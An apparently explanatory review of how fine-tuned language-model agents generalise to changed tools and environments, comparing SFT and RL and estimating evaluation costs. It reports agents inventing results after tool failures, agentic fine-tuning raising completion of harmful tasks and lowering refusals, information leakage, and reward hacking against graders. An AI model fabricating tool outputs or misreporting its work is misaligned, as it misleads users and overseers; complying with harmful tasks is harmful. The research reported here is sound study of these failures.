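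Performance fell by an average of 1.38% when the range was up to 20% wider than in training, and by 5.10% when it was 80% to 100% wider. An agent that always picks the middle action already scores about 75% on this measure, so these falls are larger than they look. The agents that did best within the training range tended to lose the most outside it (correlation 0.66).

A scale like this is hard to build for language-model agents, because there is no obvious way to tell whether a renamed tool is further from training than an empty reply. Lv and colleagues instead change one part of the environment at a time and compare the losses.

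### A sandbox of places and phone numbers

Their sandbox is a database of places in Beijing, with a name, phone number, district, coordinates and category for each. They replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings so that the model couldn't answer from memory. The agent has 12 tools, most of which turn one piece of information into another. To find a phone number from a name, for example, it has to look up the coordinates first and use them to get the number. Tasks take between one and six steps. The 6,050 training samples and 880 test samples use separate parts of the database.

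Lv and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT for 800 steps and another with RL for 280 steps, by which point both had levelled off on unchanged tasks. They then tested both models in four tiers: perception (understanding the request and the tools), interaction (responding to what the tools return), reasoning (working out the right rules and steps) and internalisation (recognising unsolvable tasks and transferring to a new domain). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Where they changed two or three tools in separate tests, the score is the average.

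| What changes | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Request reworded | 20.9 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Request padded with irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Tool renamed with a synonym | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Tool renamed with a random identifier | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar tool now does something else | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
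| Tool returns an error | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Message says to use another tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Message says to use another value | 29.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 |
| Discount rule changes | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Order of tools reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| New domain (medical registration) | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The scores cover all 880 tasks, including many that never use the changed tool, so they understate how often an agent fails when it needs that tool.

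**Perception.** Renaming the field that holds a tool's parameters caused neither agent trouble. Renaming the tools themselves did more harm, especially to the SFT agent. Inserting a "1" into the name of the adult-ticket tool, to make `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, lowered the SFT agent's score to 66.9%, while the RL agent scored 90.9%.

The hardest perception test keeps a tool's familiar name but changes what the tool does. For instance, according to its new description, the distance tool returns a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai for testing connections, and a new tool does the original job. In one failed rollout, the agent acknowledged that the distance tool returned this fixed distance but used the tool anyway.

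RL did worse than SFT when the user's request changed. Adding pleasantries and background around the request lowered the RL agent's score by 30 points and the SFT agent's by 7, so the RL agent went from 9 points ahead to 14 behind. The cause is unclear, but the result shows that RL is not more robust than SFT to every kind of shift.

The gap between the RL and SFT agents was largest when a tool returned an error message that named a replacement. The RL agent usually switched to the new tool, while the SFT agent tended to carry on as if the original call had worked. In a similar test, the distance tool returned a message that it now required "mode=3". The RL agent repeated the call with the new value. The SFT agent mentioned the new mode, made up a meaning for it and called an unrelated tool.

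Lv and colleagues also score how quickly an agent adapts after a tool fails, where 1 means immediately. When the error message named a replacement, the untrained model scored between 0.72 and 1.00, depending on the tool. The RL agent scored at least 0.99, but the SFT agent scored only 0.12 to 0.32, so SFT had suppressed something the model could already do. They argue that the SFT model never sees a reason to change its plan because every call in its demonstrations succeeds, whereas an RL agent that ignores an error usually loses the reward.

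RL's advantage nearly disappeared when the tool returned nothing. A backup tool was available, but no message pointed to it, and both agents lost about a third of their usual score. RL seems to have preserved the ability to follow an explicit correction much better than the ability to notice when one is needed.

**Reasoning.** The discount tests change the factor by which a ticket tool multiplies the price. In one sample, the tool returned a discounted price of 18.8 and its description gave the new factor as 0.1, so the original price was 188. The SFT agent wrote that 18.8 divided by 0.1 is 94, which is the answer for a factor of 0.2, one of the two used in training. The RL agent's score did not fall in these tests.

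Both agents lost about 52% of their usual scores when the dependencies between tools were reversed. In training, the agent could use a name to find coordinates, coordinates to find a phone number, and a phone number to find a name. The test reversed these directions, and the documentation described the new ones, but both agents often acted as though the old ones still applied.

The SFT score on this test may be unstable. It rose from 15.1% after 600 training steps to 39.7% after 800, while the score on unchanged tasks rose by less than a point. RL and SFT look about equal on reversed order at 800 steps, but RL would have looked far better at 600.

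**Internalisation.** In the new domain, the tools looked up clinics and hotlines instead of places and phone numbers, but they fitted together in the same way. The RL agent kept 96% of its usual score and the SFT agent kept 72%. Together with the reversed-order test, this suggests that a complete change of vocabulary can matter less than a change in the underlying procedure.

The other tests in this tier make the task impossible, either by removing necessary information from the request or by breaking a tool that has no substitute. The right response is to report that the task can't be done. After a fatal tool error, the untrained model did so 12.2% of the time and the SFT agent 0.2%. In one example, the SFT agent received an error saying that a tool was unavailable, then claimed to have used it to calculate a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The RL agent usually recognised the failure but often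 made up an answer as well. In one rollout, it said that the tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise". Every training task had an answer, so neither method taught the model to stop when a task was impossible.

### How bad are these failures?

Both fully trained agents still beat the untrained model in every row of the table, so their held-out gains are positive, and "failure" here means losing part of a large improvement. Training did make the SFT agent worse than the untrained model in a few respects, including refusing impossible tasks and following redirections. Its earlier checkpoints also scored 13% to 17% on reversed order, below the untrained model's 20%.

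Further training had mixed effects on robustness in Lv and colleagues' results, although they describe a decline. When the adult-ticket tool's function changed, the RL agent kept 82% of its usual score after 40 steps and 70% after 280. The share fell because its usual score rose faster than its score with the changed tool, which went from 44.2% to 64.3%. The SFT agent improved on both measures, keeping 32% of its usual score after 200 steps and 50% after 800.

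A sandbox omits much of real deployment, so Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from Amap, a Chinese mapping company, and retrained both agents. The main patterns reappeared, including the SFT agent's failure to follow redirections. This is evidence that the failures don't come from artificial tool outputs, although 11 of the 12 tools were still simulated.

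### "SFT memorises, RL generalises"

The comparison between SFT and RL goes back to Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a street-navigation task, then tested it with one rule changed in each. In the card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, training used compass directions ("northeast") and the test used relative ones ("slightly left").

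On the text version of the navigation task, further SFT lowered the share of correct steps under the new rule from 80.8% to 1.3%, while RL raised it to 91.8%. The effect was smaller in the card game, where SFT lowered the score from 11.5% to 3.4% and RL raised it to 15.0%. The RL model was first trained with SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the format of its answers. The experiment therefore compares adding RL after some SFT with continuing SFT.

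In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues investigated why SFT fails in tests like these. They trained models to solve Sokoban puzzles with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use numbers instead. Success fell to almost zero. To find out whether the models had lost the skill or were ignoring the instruction, the researchers built a fake environment in which the prompt still asked for numbers but only the old words worked. The models did about as well there as on the original task, which showed that they could still solve the puzzles but kept using the commands from training.

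The remedy was to name the directions with four random words in each training example and define them in the prompt, so the model had to read the definitions. Scores with unfamiliar commands rose sharply, and performance on the original task hardly changed. To solve larger puzzles, the model also needed demonstrations that included step-by-step reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL in these tests.

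The comparison may also be unfair because RL often gets more data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. In the usual set-up, RL generates eight attempts per problem, while SFT gets one correct solution. When they gave SFT as many attempts as RL, about 138,000 including wrong ones, SFT generalised about as well. SFT did better than RL when 90% of its data came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, also treats the gap as a data problem and proposes filtering the SFT examples.

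These results show that SFT can generalise well with the right data, but they don't make RL unnecessary. The best data in the mathematics study came mostly from a model already trained with RL, as did Lin and colleagues' reasoning demonstrations. Only varying the commands worked without RL, because an ordinary search algorithm produced those demonstrations. The mathematics study also did not test agents.

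The sandbox study is open to both objections, because its SFT demonstrations always used the same tool names and its RL agent made eight attempts at each task. But the RL agent also trained with fixed tool names and coped much better than the SFT agent when they changed, so fixed prompts can't be the whole explanation. Earlier work reviewed by Lin and colleagues found that RL keeps a model closer to its starting point than SFT does. That would fit the redirection results, where the untrained model adapted well and RL preserved this ability.

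### Training on disturbed trajectories

If SFT fails because its demonstrations are too uniform, adding disturbances to them should help. The method that Lv and colleagues propose, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), is ordinary SFT with about 30% of the data altered in one of three ways:

- **Unexpected feedback:** a tool returns a message such as a redirection, and the demonstration shows the agent adapting to it.
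- **Unsolvable tasks:** a tool fails with no alternative, and the demonstration ends in a refusal.
- **Altered names:** a second model rewrites or adds noise to the tools' names and documentation.

They evaluated PAFT on one difficult test from each tier. The first three columns below give the change in accuracy relative to unchanged tasks, and the last gives the refusal rate on impossible tasks. All the agents trained for 800 steps.

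| Training data | Familiar tool, new function | Redirection to another tool | Reversed order | Refusal after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| All three disturbances | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |
| Unexpected feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Unsolvable tasks only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Altered names only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |

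The improvement is large, but the exact numbers should be treated with caution. The −50.4 is a 50.4% drop from the usual score, not a drop of 50.4 points, and it comes only from the adult-ticket tool, which had the largest loss of the three tools tested. The −45.3 and −28.0 don't match the detailed results elsewhere in the paper, which give losses of 21% to 41% for redirection and 52% for reversed order.

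The baseline is also uncertain. After 200 steps, PAFT's change on the first test is +28.6. If the baseline were PAFT's own score on unchanged tasks, the agent would have done much better with a misleading tool than with a normal one. More likely, Lv and colleagues compared PAFT with the ordinary SFT agent's score on unchanged tasks. They don't report PAFT's own score on those tasks, so it isn't clear whether the more robust agent performs worse in normal use.

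#### How similar are the disturbances to the tests?

The training and test disturbances are very similar in kind: the agent trains on redirections and fatal errors, and two of the four tests consist of the same types. Lv and colleagues generated the training disturbances without using the specific variations in the test set, so the agent had not seen the exact test cases. The result is still best described as generalisation to new examples of a familiar disturbance.

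The agents in the last three rows of the table faced a harder test, because each trained on only one kind of disturbance. Without unsolvable examples in training, refusal never rose above 2.1%. Without unexpected feedback, the loss on redirection stayed above 34%. Some training did transfer to other disturbances. Training on unexpected feedback reduced the loss on the first test from 50.4 to 30.1, and training on altered names reduced the loss on reversed order from 28.0 to 10.6. Some of the reversed tools also had new names, which may explain part of the second improvement.

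A developer who knows what is likely to change can therefore prepare an agent for it with fairly little effort. There is much weaker evidence that PAFT prepares an agent for changes its developer did not think of. Lin and colleagues used renamed actions in both training and testing, so their random commands have the same limitation.

#### Does the agent now refuse too much?

An agent that refused every task would score 100% on the refusal test, which includes only impossible tasks. Lv and colleagues do not report how often PAFT refuses tasks it could solve. The other three tests show that PAFT does not refuse every task, because their tasks are solvable and its accuracy stayed high.

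The more informative test would be a tool that fails while an unmentioned backup is available. This failure looks much like the fatal errors the agent learned to answer with a refusal. Lv and colleagues ran this test on the ordinary SFT and RL agents but don't report it for PAFT. The redirection test is easier in this respect because the error message names the replacement.

### Refusing harmful requests

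Agents should also refuse harmful tasks that they are able to do. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, but fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks can weaken this behaviour. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ordinary web-navigation and coding demonstrations. They also fine-tuned two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash, on the coding demonstrations only. They measured how often each agent refused and completed harmful tasks before and after fine-tuning.

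| Model and type of task | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
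| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

After fine-tuning, the agents completed more harmful tasks in all eight comparisons but refused less often in only six. Qwen2.5-7B refused more web tasks, yet completed four times as many harmful ones. Part of the increase must therefore come from greater competence, since a model that can barely use a website can't complete many harmful tasks on it. For Llama and Gemini, the fall in refusals was itself large enough to be a serious problem.

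The first few words of a response strongly affected whether the agent refused. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals in the web tests began with "I cannot". When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned web agent to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful task, but its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then used an automatic search to find opening phrases that would make the agent refuse harmful tasks and still complete harmless ones. These phrases raised refusal of harmful web tasks by an average of 68.3% and lowered ordinary performance by only 1.8%. The problem with "I can't" was found by testing harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and the refusal results for PAFT need the same check.

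The problem also occurs in larger models. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on harmless synthetic tool-use trajectories raised how often the model leaked information in a test scenario from 4.6% to 15.5%. However, the same fine-tuned models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests.

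## What does it cost to train and test across many environments?

Running one agent on one benchmark typically cost about $20 to $280 in model fees in 2025. Measuring transfer costs far more, because researchers have to repeat the test for every training environment, random seed and saved checkpoint. Testing for even the four-environment study by Liu and colleagues would have cost about $34,000 at commercial prices. In most controlled studies, researchers avoid such fees by running open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on their own hardware. This is one reason there is so little controlled evidence about the far larger frontier systems of 2026.

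### What one test costs

Model developers charge for each input and output token, so tokens account for most of the cost of testing an agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Its 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

That average is a poor guide to any particular test. The table gives the prices that *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected for seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks. A run is one agent attempting every task in the benchmark.

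| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median run | Most expensive run | Range per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in existing software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $0.08–32.00 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of scientific papers | 45 | $66 | $510 | $0.05–11.33 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using web search | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.05–17.14 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.02–5.37 |
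| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 | $0.00–9.62 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.01–3.61 |
| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.00–0.90 |

The seven medians add up to $790, an average of about $113 per benchmark. All 242 runs in Ndzomga's data cost about $46,000 in total. Their mean is higher, at $190 per run, because a few were very expensive. The SWE-bench figure is also low because the leaderboard uses 50 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At the same price per task, the full set would cost about $1,630.

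### Why prices vary so much

Token prices are the most obvious reason that testing costs differ between models. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1.

A model with a higher price per token doesn't always cost much more to test, because it may use far fewer tokens. *DISCERN* (2026), which tests agents on 203 scientific tasks, reports a cost of $119 for GLM-5.3 and at most $140 for a model that costs 8 to 12 times as much per token. The second model used about a seventh as many input tokens and a tenth as many output tokens.

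Token use grows faster than the length of a rollout because the agent's input at every turn includes the whole history so far. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a 20-turn rollout uses 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 input tokens, and a 40-turn rollout uses 820,000, nearly four times as many. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark in which agents judge scientific ideas, raising the limit on an agent's messages from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally.

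Caching reduces the cost of this repetition. A developer can store the part of the history that the model has already processed and charge less for it. *TraceBench* (2026) lists prices for four models, and cached input costs a tenth of the normal rate for three of them. If nine tenths of an agent's input qualified for that rate, the input bill would fall by 81%. Many published costs leave out this discount, so they are upper estimates.

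Cost also depends on the harness, which determines how much text the model sees at each step and how often the agent retries. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a $22,000 comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations. Spending more did not reliably improve results. On Online Mind2Web, one harness running Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% for $1,577, while a different harness running GPT-5 scored 42% for $171.

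Finally, repeating runs multiplies all the other costs. The leaderboard's $40,000 covered only one run of each combination of model and harness, so eight runs of each would have cost about $320,000.

### Longer tasks and newer models

The leaderboard's prices date from September 2025, and agents are now tested on much longer tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 tasks, such as repairing a scientific analysis or working out how an unfamiliar program behaves, with up to three hours for each task. At list prices and without caching discounts, running the 77 tasks once cost $285 for the cheapest model, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, and $30,581 for the most expensive, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The median model cost $18.83 per task, about ten times the leaderboard's average. Running all 15 models once cost about $56,000, more than Kapoor and colleagues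 spent on nine benchmarks.

Most of the difference in cost per task between OpenAI's two models came from token prices. GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $68, but Astra used only 18% more tokens, so its average price per token must have been about five times as high. Among the cheaper models, MiniMax M3 cost less per token than Hunyuan hy4 but used 16 times as many tokens, so each task cost nearly six times as much.

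Between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved, because a failing agent usually keeps going until its time runs out. The first hour accounted for 18% of spending and 58% of the solutions, while the third hour accounted for 51% of spending and 21% of the solutions. Transfer is therefore probably more expensive to measure than ordinary performance, because a fine-tuned agent fails more often in environments it hasn't trained in, and those environments make up most of a transfer matrix.

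Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) spent about $100,000 on model fees for *Beyond Final Scores*, a study of agents that improve software and machine-learning models. In the main part of the study, seven models attempted each of 36 tasks three times, for a total of 756 rollouts. Mean costs without caching discounts ranged from $3.90 per rollout for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. The rest of the money paid for extra experiments, such as changing the harness or giving agents notes from earlier attempts.

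### How much computation should the agent get?

Anyone testing an agent must decide how many tokens it may use. *More compute, more capability*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed as many as 50 million. On two software-engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

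The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and AISI expects a week-long task to take billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task it estimated frontier models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

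At GPT-5.5's list price of $5 per million input tokens, 2.5 million tokens cost $12.50 and 50 million cost $250. If every token were cached, they would cost $1.25 and $25. These figures exclude output tokens, which cost more.

Extra tokens do not always improve results. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs. AISI suggests that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it wrote.

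A token limit could also distort a transfer matrix. An agent that has learned shortcuts in its training environment will probably finish well within the limit there, but may need many more steps elsewhere. The limit would then lower the held-out scores more than the held-in score and make the generalisation gap look larger than it is. AISI did not compare agents before and after fine-tuning, so the size of this effect is unknown.

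One long rollout can supply a score at every shorter time limit, so testing several limits need not multiply the cost. The experimenter still has to pay for the longest rollout. Li, Li and colleagues scored each attempt every 30 minutes and found that a one-hour limit would have put Hunyuan hy4 in ninth place instead of fourth.

### The bill for a transfer matrix

The cost of a transfer study follows from its design:

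total cost = R × s × (C + k × E × T × a × p)

- R is the number of training sets, each of which may contain one environment or several.
- s is the number of random seeds, or repeated training runs for each set.
- C is the cost of one training run.
- k is the number of checkpoints tested from each run.
- E is the number of test environments.
- T is the number of tasks in each environment, a is the number of attempts at each task, and p is the price of one rollout.

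The formula assumes that all environments are the same size and price. If they aren't, the total is the sum of each environment's T × a × p.

For their main results, Liu and colleagues trained and tested in three environments from one starting checkpoint and in four from the other, which gives 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25 cells. Each cell combines the last four checkpoints from each of three seeds, so one cell takes 12 evaluations and all 25 take 300. At $113 per evaluation, the average of Ndzomga's seven medians, the testing would cost about $34,000.

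This cost is an estimate based on commercial prices. Liu and colleagues will have spent much less, because they ran an 8-billion-parameter model on their own processors. The next table shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed price.

| Assumed price of one evaluation | Cost of 300 evaluations |
|---|---|
| $7 (140 tasks at 5 cents each, a cheap open model) | $2,100 |
| $113 (average of the seven medians) | $34,000 |
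| $190 (mean of all 242 leaderboard runs) | $57,000 |
| $1,450 (77 long terminal tasks, median model) | $435,000 |
| $30,581 (77 long terminal tasks, GPT-6 Astra) | $9.2 million |

The 5-cent price comes from *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test of agents in everyday services, which estimates that 1,000 rollouts of about 20 turns cost $50 with DeepSeek-V3.2. That estimate matches the paper's token counts and prices, but some of its other estimates don't. For example, it gives $500 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the same token counts and the listed prices imply $1,050.

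Running a model locally avoids fees, but the computing still costs money. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) lists fees of zero for the small models its researchers ran themselves, and notes that these figures exclude the cost of local computing.

The size of the test sets matters as much as the price. Benchmarks in Ndzomga's table average 140 tasks, while Liu and colleagues set aside 500 shopping requests for testing in WebShop. WebShop accounts for seven of the 25 cells, or 84 evaluations. If each evaluation used all 500 requests, WebShop alone would need 42,000 rollouts, nearly twice as many as the whole leaderboard.

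A published matrix also shows only some of a study's runs. Liu and colleagues' matrix has 25 cells, but the total rises to 82 when it includes their runs with added text, without step-by-step reasoning or with longer training. If all 82 followed the same procedure, testing would take 984 evaluations and cost about $111,000 at $113 each.

#### Growth with the square of the number of environments

In a full transfer matrix, every environment is used for both training and testing, so R and E both equal the number of environments, n. The number of training runs is proportional to n, but evaluations are proportional to n². The table uses three seeds, four checkpoints and $113 per evaluation.

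| Environments | Training runs | Evaluations | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 192 | $22,000 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,200 | $136,000 |
| 20 | 60 | 4,800 | $542,000 |
| 50 | 150 | 30,000 | $3.4 million |

The number of possible experiments can grow even faster when agents train in several environments. Five environments give 31 possible training sets, and an agent can train in all five in 120 orders. Xi and colleagues tried only a few of these orders.

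A developer who has already chosen the training environments can train one agent on all of them and test it in ten others. This takes 120 evaluations with the same seeds and checkpoints and costs about $14,000. The full matrix is needed only to find out which training environments transfer to which others.

### What training adds

Reinforcement learning uses far more rollouts than testing does. Each training run by Liu and colleagues had 150 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task, or 19,200 rollouts. That is almost as many as the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard generated. The 25-cell matrix needed 21 runs, or about 403,000 rollouts.

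Training a small model this way is affordable. Liu and colleagues used eight Nvidia A100 processors. Hugging Face assumes rental prices of $1.50 an hour for the weaker A10 and $2.50 for the stronger H100. At $2 an hour, between those two prices, eight A100s would cost $384 a day. If each run took one day, the 21 runs would cost about $8,000, a quarter of the testing bill at commercial prices.

Frontier models cost far more to train. Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation per task during RL. At that rate, one run on 1,000 tasks, the number Mehta and colleagues used for GLM 4.6, would cost $2.4 million, and 21 runs about $50 million. This is a rough extrapolation from one company's estimate, but it shows why nobody has published a frontier-scale matrix with three seeds per environment.

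Testing several checkpoints adds another easily overlooked cost. Hugging Face gives the pre-training example of Pythia, whose developers released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, or 2,464 in total. Testing them all could cost more than training the models did. Liu and colleagues saved ten checkpoints per run, one every 15 steps, and testing all of them would have multiplied their evaluation costs by 2.5.

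### Building environments and graders

Public environments such as ALFWorld are free, but few exist, and new ones are expensive. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. The buyer pays once and can reuse the copy to train later models.

Environments that replicate more complex software cost more. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed or corresponded with 18 people at AI developers and companies that build environments. One of these people estimated that a good replica of the messaging application Slack costs around $300,000. Several agreed that a single task costs between $200 and $2,000, with rare, complex software tasks reaching $20,000. Exclusive rights raise the price four- or fivefold.

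Tasks can therefore cost more than the environment they belong to. A copied website with 100 tasks would cost between $40,000 and $220,000. Even at the lower figure, ten such environments would cost $400,000, almost three times as much as testing the ten-environment matrix above. Testing costs grow faster than construction costs, which rise only in proportion to the number of environments, so at this price testing would become the larger cost at about 30 environments.

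Part of the price of a task goes towards its grader, the program or model that decides whether the agent succeeded. A grader used in training has to withstand reward hacking, in which the agent earns the reward without doing the task. For example, an agent might look up the correct fix for a coding task in a later version of the project. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that making a grader robust usually takes many rounds of revision.

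Developers also have to check how hard each task is, because a task that the model always solves or never solves teaches it nothing. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per rollout, 128 attempts would cost $235, which is more than the price of the cheapest tasks.

Automation can reduce these costs. SWE-rebench, described by Kourabi and Patel, automatically turned 21,336 of 450,000 code changes from public repositories into tasks, a yield of about 5%. Models can also write the tasks. For *EnactToM* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep track of what others know, generating a candidate task cost $0.74. Most candidates failed the quality checks, so each accepted task cost $9.70. Checking an existing task with Claude Opus 4.7 costs $0.40 to $0.80, according to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large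 Language Models* (2026).

A $10 task may not replace a $2,000 one. Experts in medicine or finance design many of the expensive tasks, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that careless, AI-written copies of websites are often too buggy to be useful. If Mechanize's estimate is right, a developer who trains on a poor task saves at most $2,000 on the task and may waste $2,400 of computation.

### Slow environments and environments that keep state

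A text-based household simulation responds almost instantly, but other environments take hours. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on one processor for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. One pass takes 1,800 processor-hours, which Hugging Face prices at $2,700, and model fees for OpenAI's o1-preview roughly double that cost. *ResearchGym* (2026), which has agents carry out AI research, estimates that a complete run costs over $300 in model fees and about $360 in processor time.

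Slow environments are an even bigger problem in training, because each step of RL has to wait for rollouts from the current model. If Liu and colleagues had used three-hour tasks and run all 128 attempts in each step at once, a single run of 150 steps would have taken 450 hours, or nearly 19 days. Some training systems don't wait for the slowest attempts, but then the model learns partly from rollouts by an older version of itself.

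Running many attempts at once also requires many copies of the environment. If one agent buys the last item in a shop, the next agent faces a different task. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so every attempt has to start from the same state. Software in a container is easy to copy and reset, but a live website isn't. Its owner may also refuse access, as Amazon does with most AI agents. This is a major reason developers pay for copies of websites.

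Training and testing across many environments also takes human labour. Before Kapoor and colleagues built a shared harness, setting up one benchmark could take a person-week. Testing one agent at a time could take weeks, so they spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines and finished in hours. After an expensive set of runs, they also had to discard the results from one customer-service harness because it had leaked test data to the agents. Liu and colleagues had to write a new interface between SciWorld and the training software because the two were incompatible.

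### What researchers cut, and what it costs them

Cached tokens, rented processors and parallel machines reduce the price of a rollout without changing what the agent does, so these savings don't affect a study's conclusion. Publishing complete rollouts would let other researchers reuse them instead of paying for the same test again.

Other savings reduce the amount of evidence, and each one limits the conclusion in a different way.

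Training with one seed per environment instead of three cuts the cost of both training and testing by two thirds. But if one environment then appears to transfer better than another, the experimenter can't tell whether the difference is due to chance. Results vary enough between attempts to matter even without retraining. In the study by Li, Yang and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they averaged three attempts, but only 0.122 when they took the best of the three.

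**Testing only the final checkpoint** would have reduced the 300 evaluations to 75. This is risky when scores are still changing. In the sandbox study by Lv and colleagues, for example, the SFT agent's score with reversed tools was still changing.

**Fewer test environments.** Dropping a test environment saves a column of the matrix but can change the average substantially, as dropping BabyAI would have done in the study by Xi and colleagues. Testing variations of a single environment, as Lv and colleagues did, takes fewer resources but gives little information about unrelated environments.

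Testing on fewer tasks makes the results less precise. With 50 tasks and one attempt at each, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. That may be precise enough to detect a held-in gain of 60 points, but not a held-out gain of 3. Ndzomga shows that a carefully chosen set of tasks can preserve the ranking of agents, but a transfer study must also measure the size of the gain.

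**Shorter or simpler tasks.** Li, Li and colleagues set their three-hour limit to control costs, although some agents were still improving when it expired. PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate research papers. A cheaper version, in which agents write the code but don't run the experiments, costs about $4,200 instead of $9,500. A good score on this version is evidence that an agent can write research code, but not that its experiments would work.

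Using a model of 3 to 8 billion parameters probably saves more than any other choice, and it makes repeated training possible. It also leaves the most important gap in the evidence, which is whether the results hold for frontier systems. More seeds and tasks would make the results for small models more precise but would not fill that gap. Even the 3B and 7B models in the study by Xi and colleagues often differed. A less expensive way to check larger models would be to train one in two or three environments whose effects differ clearly in small models, and see whether the differences remain.

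## How many environments and repeated runs does a claim of generalisation need?

To show that fine-tuning helps agents in unfamiliar environments generally, researchers would probably need to test them in dozens of environments. The two main controlled studies test each trained agent in at most four. Judging by the results of Xi and colleagues, detecting an average change of 3 points would take between about 11 and 139 test environments, depending on where the agent trained. These estimates come from a 7-billion-parameter model, and results for the frontier systems of 2026 may vary more or less between environments. A claim about a few named environments requires testing only in those environments, but still with enough tasks, attempts and training runs.

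### Four sources of variation

If someone repeated a transfer study from scratch, the mean held-out gain would come out differently for four reasons:

- **Environments:** training helps in some test environments and hurts in others, so the result depends on which ones the experimenter picks.
- **Tasks:** each environment contributes only a sample of its possible tasks.
- **Attempts:** the same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time.
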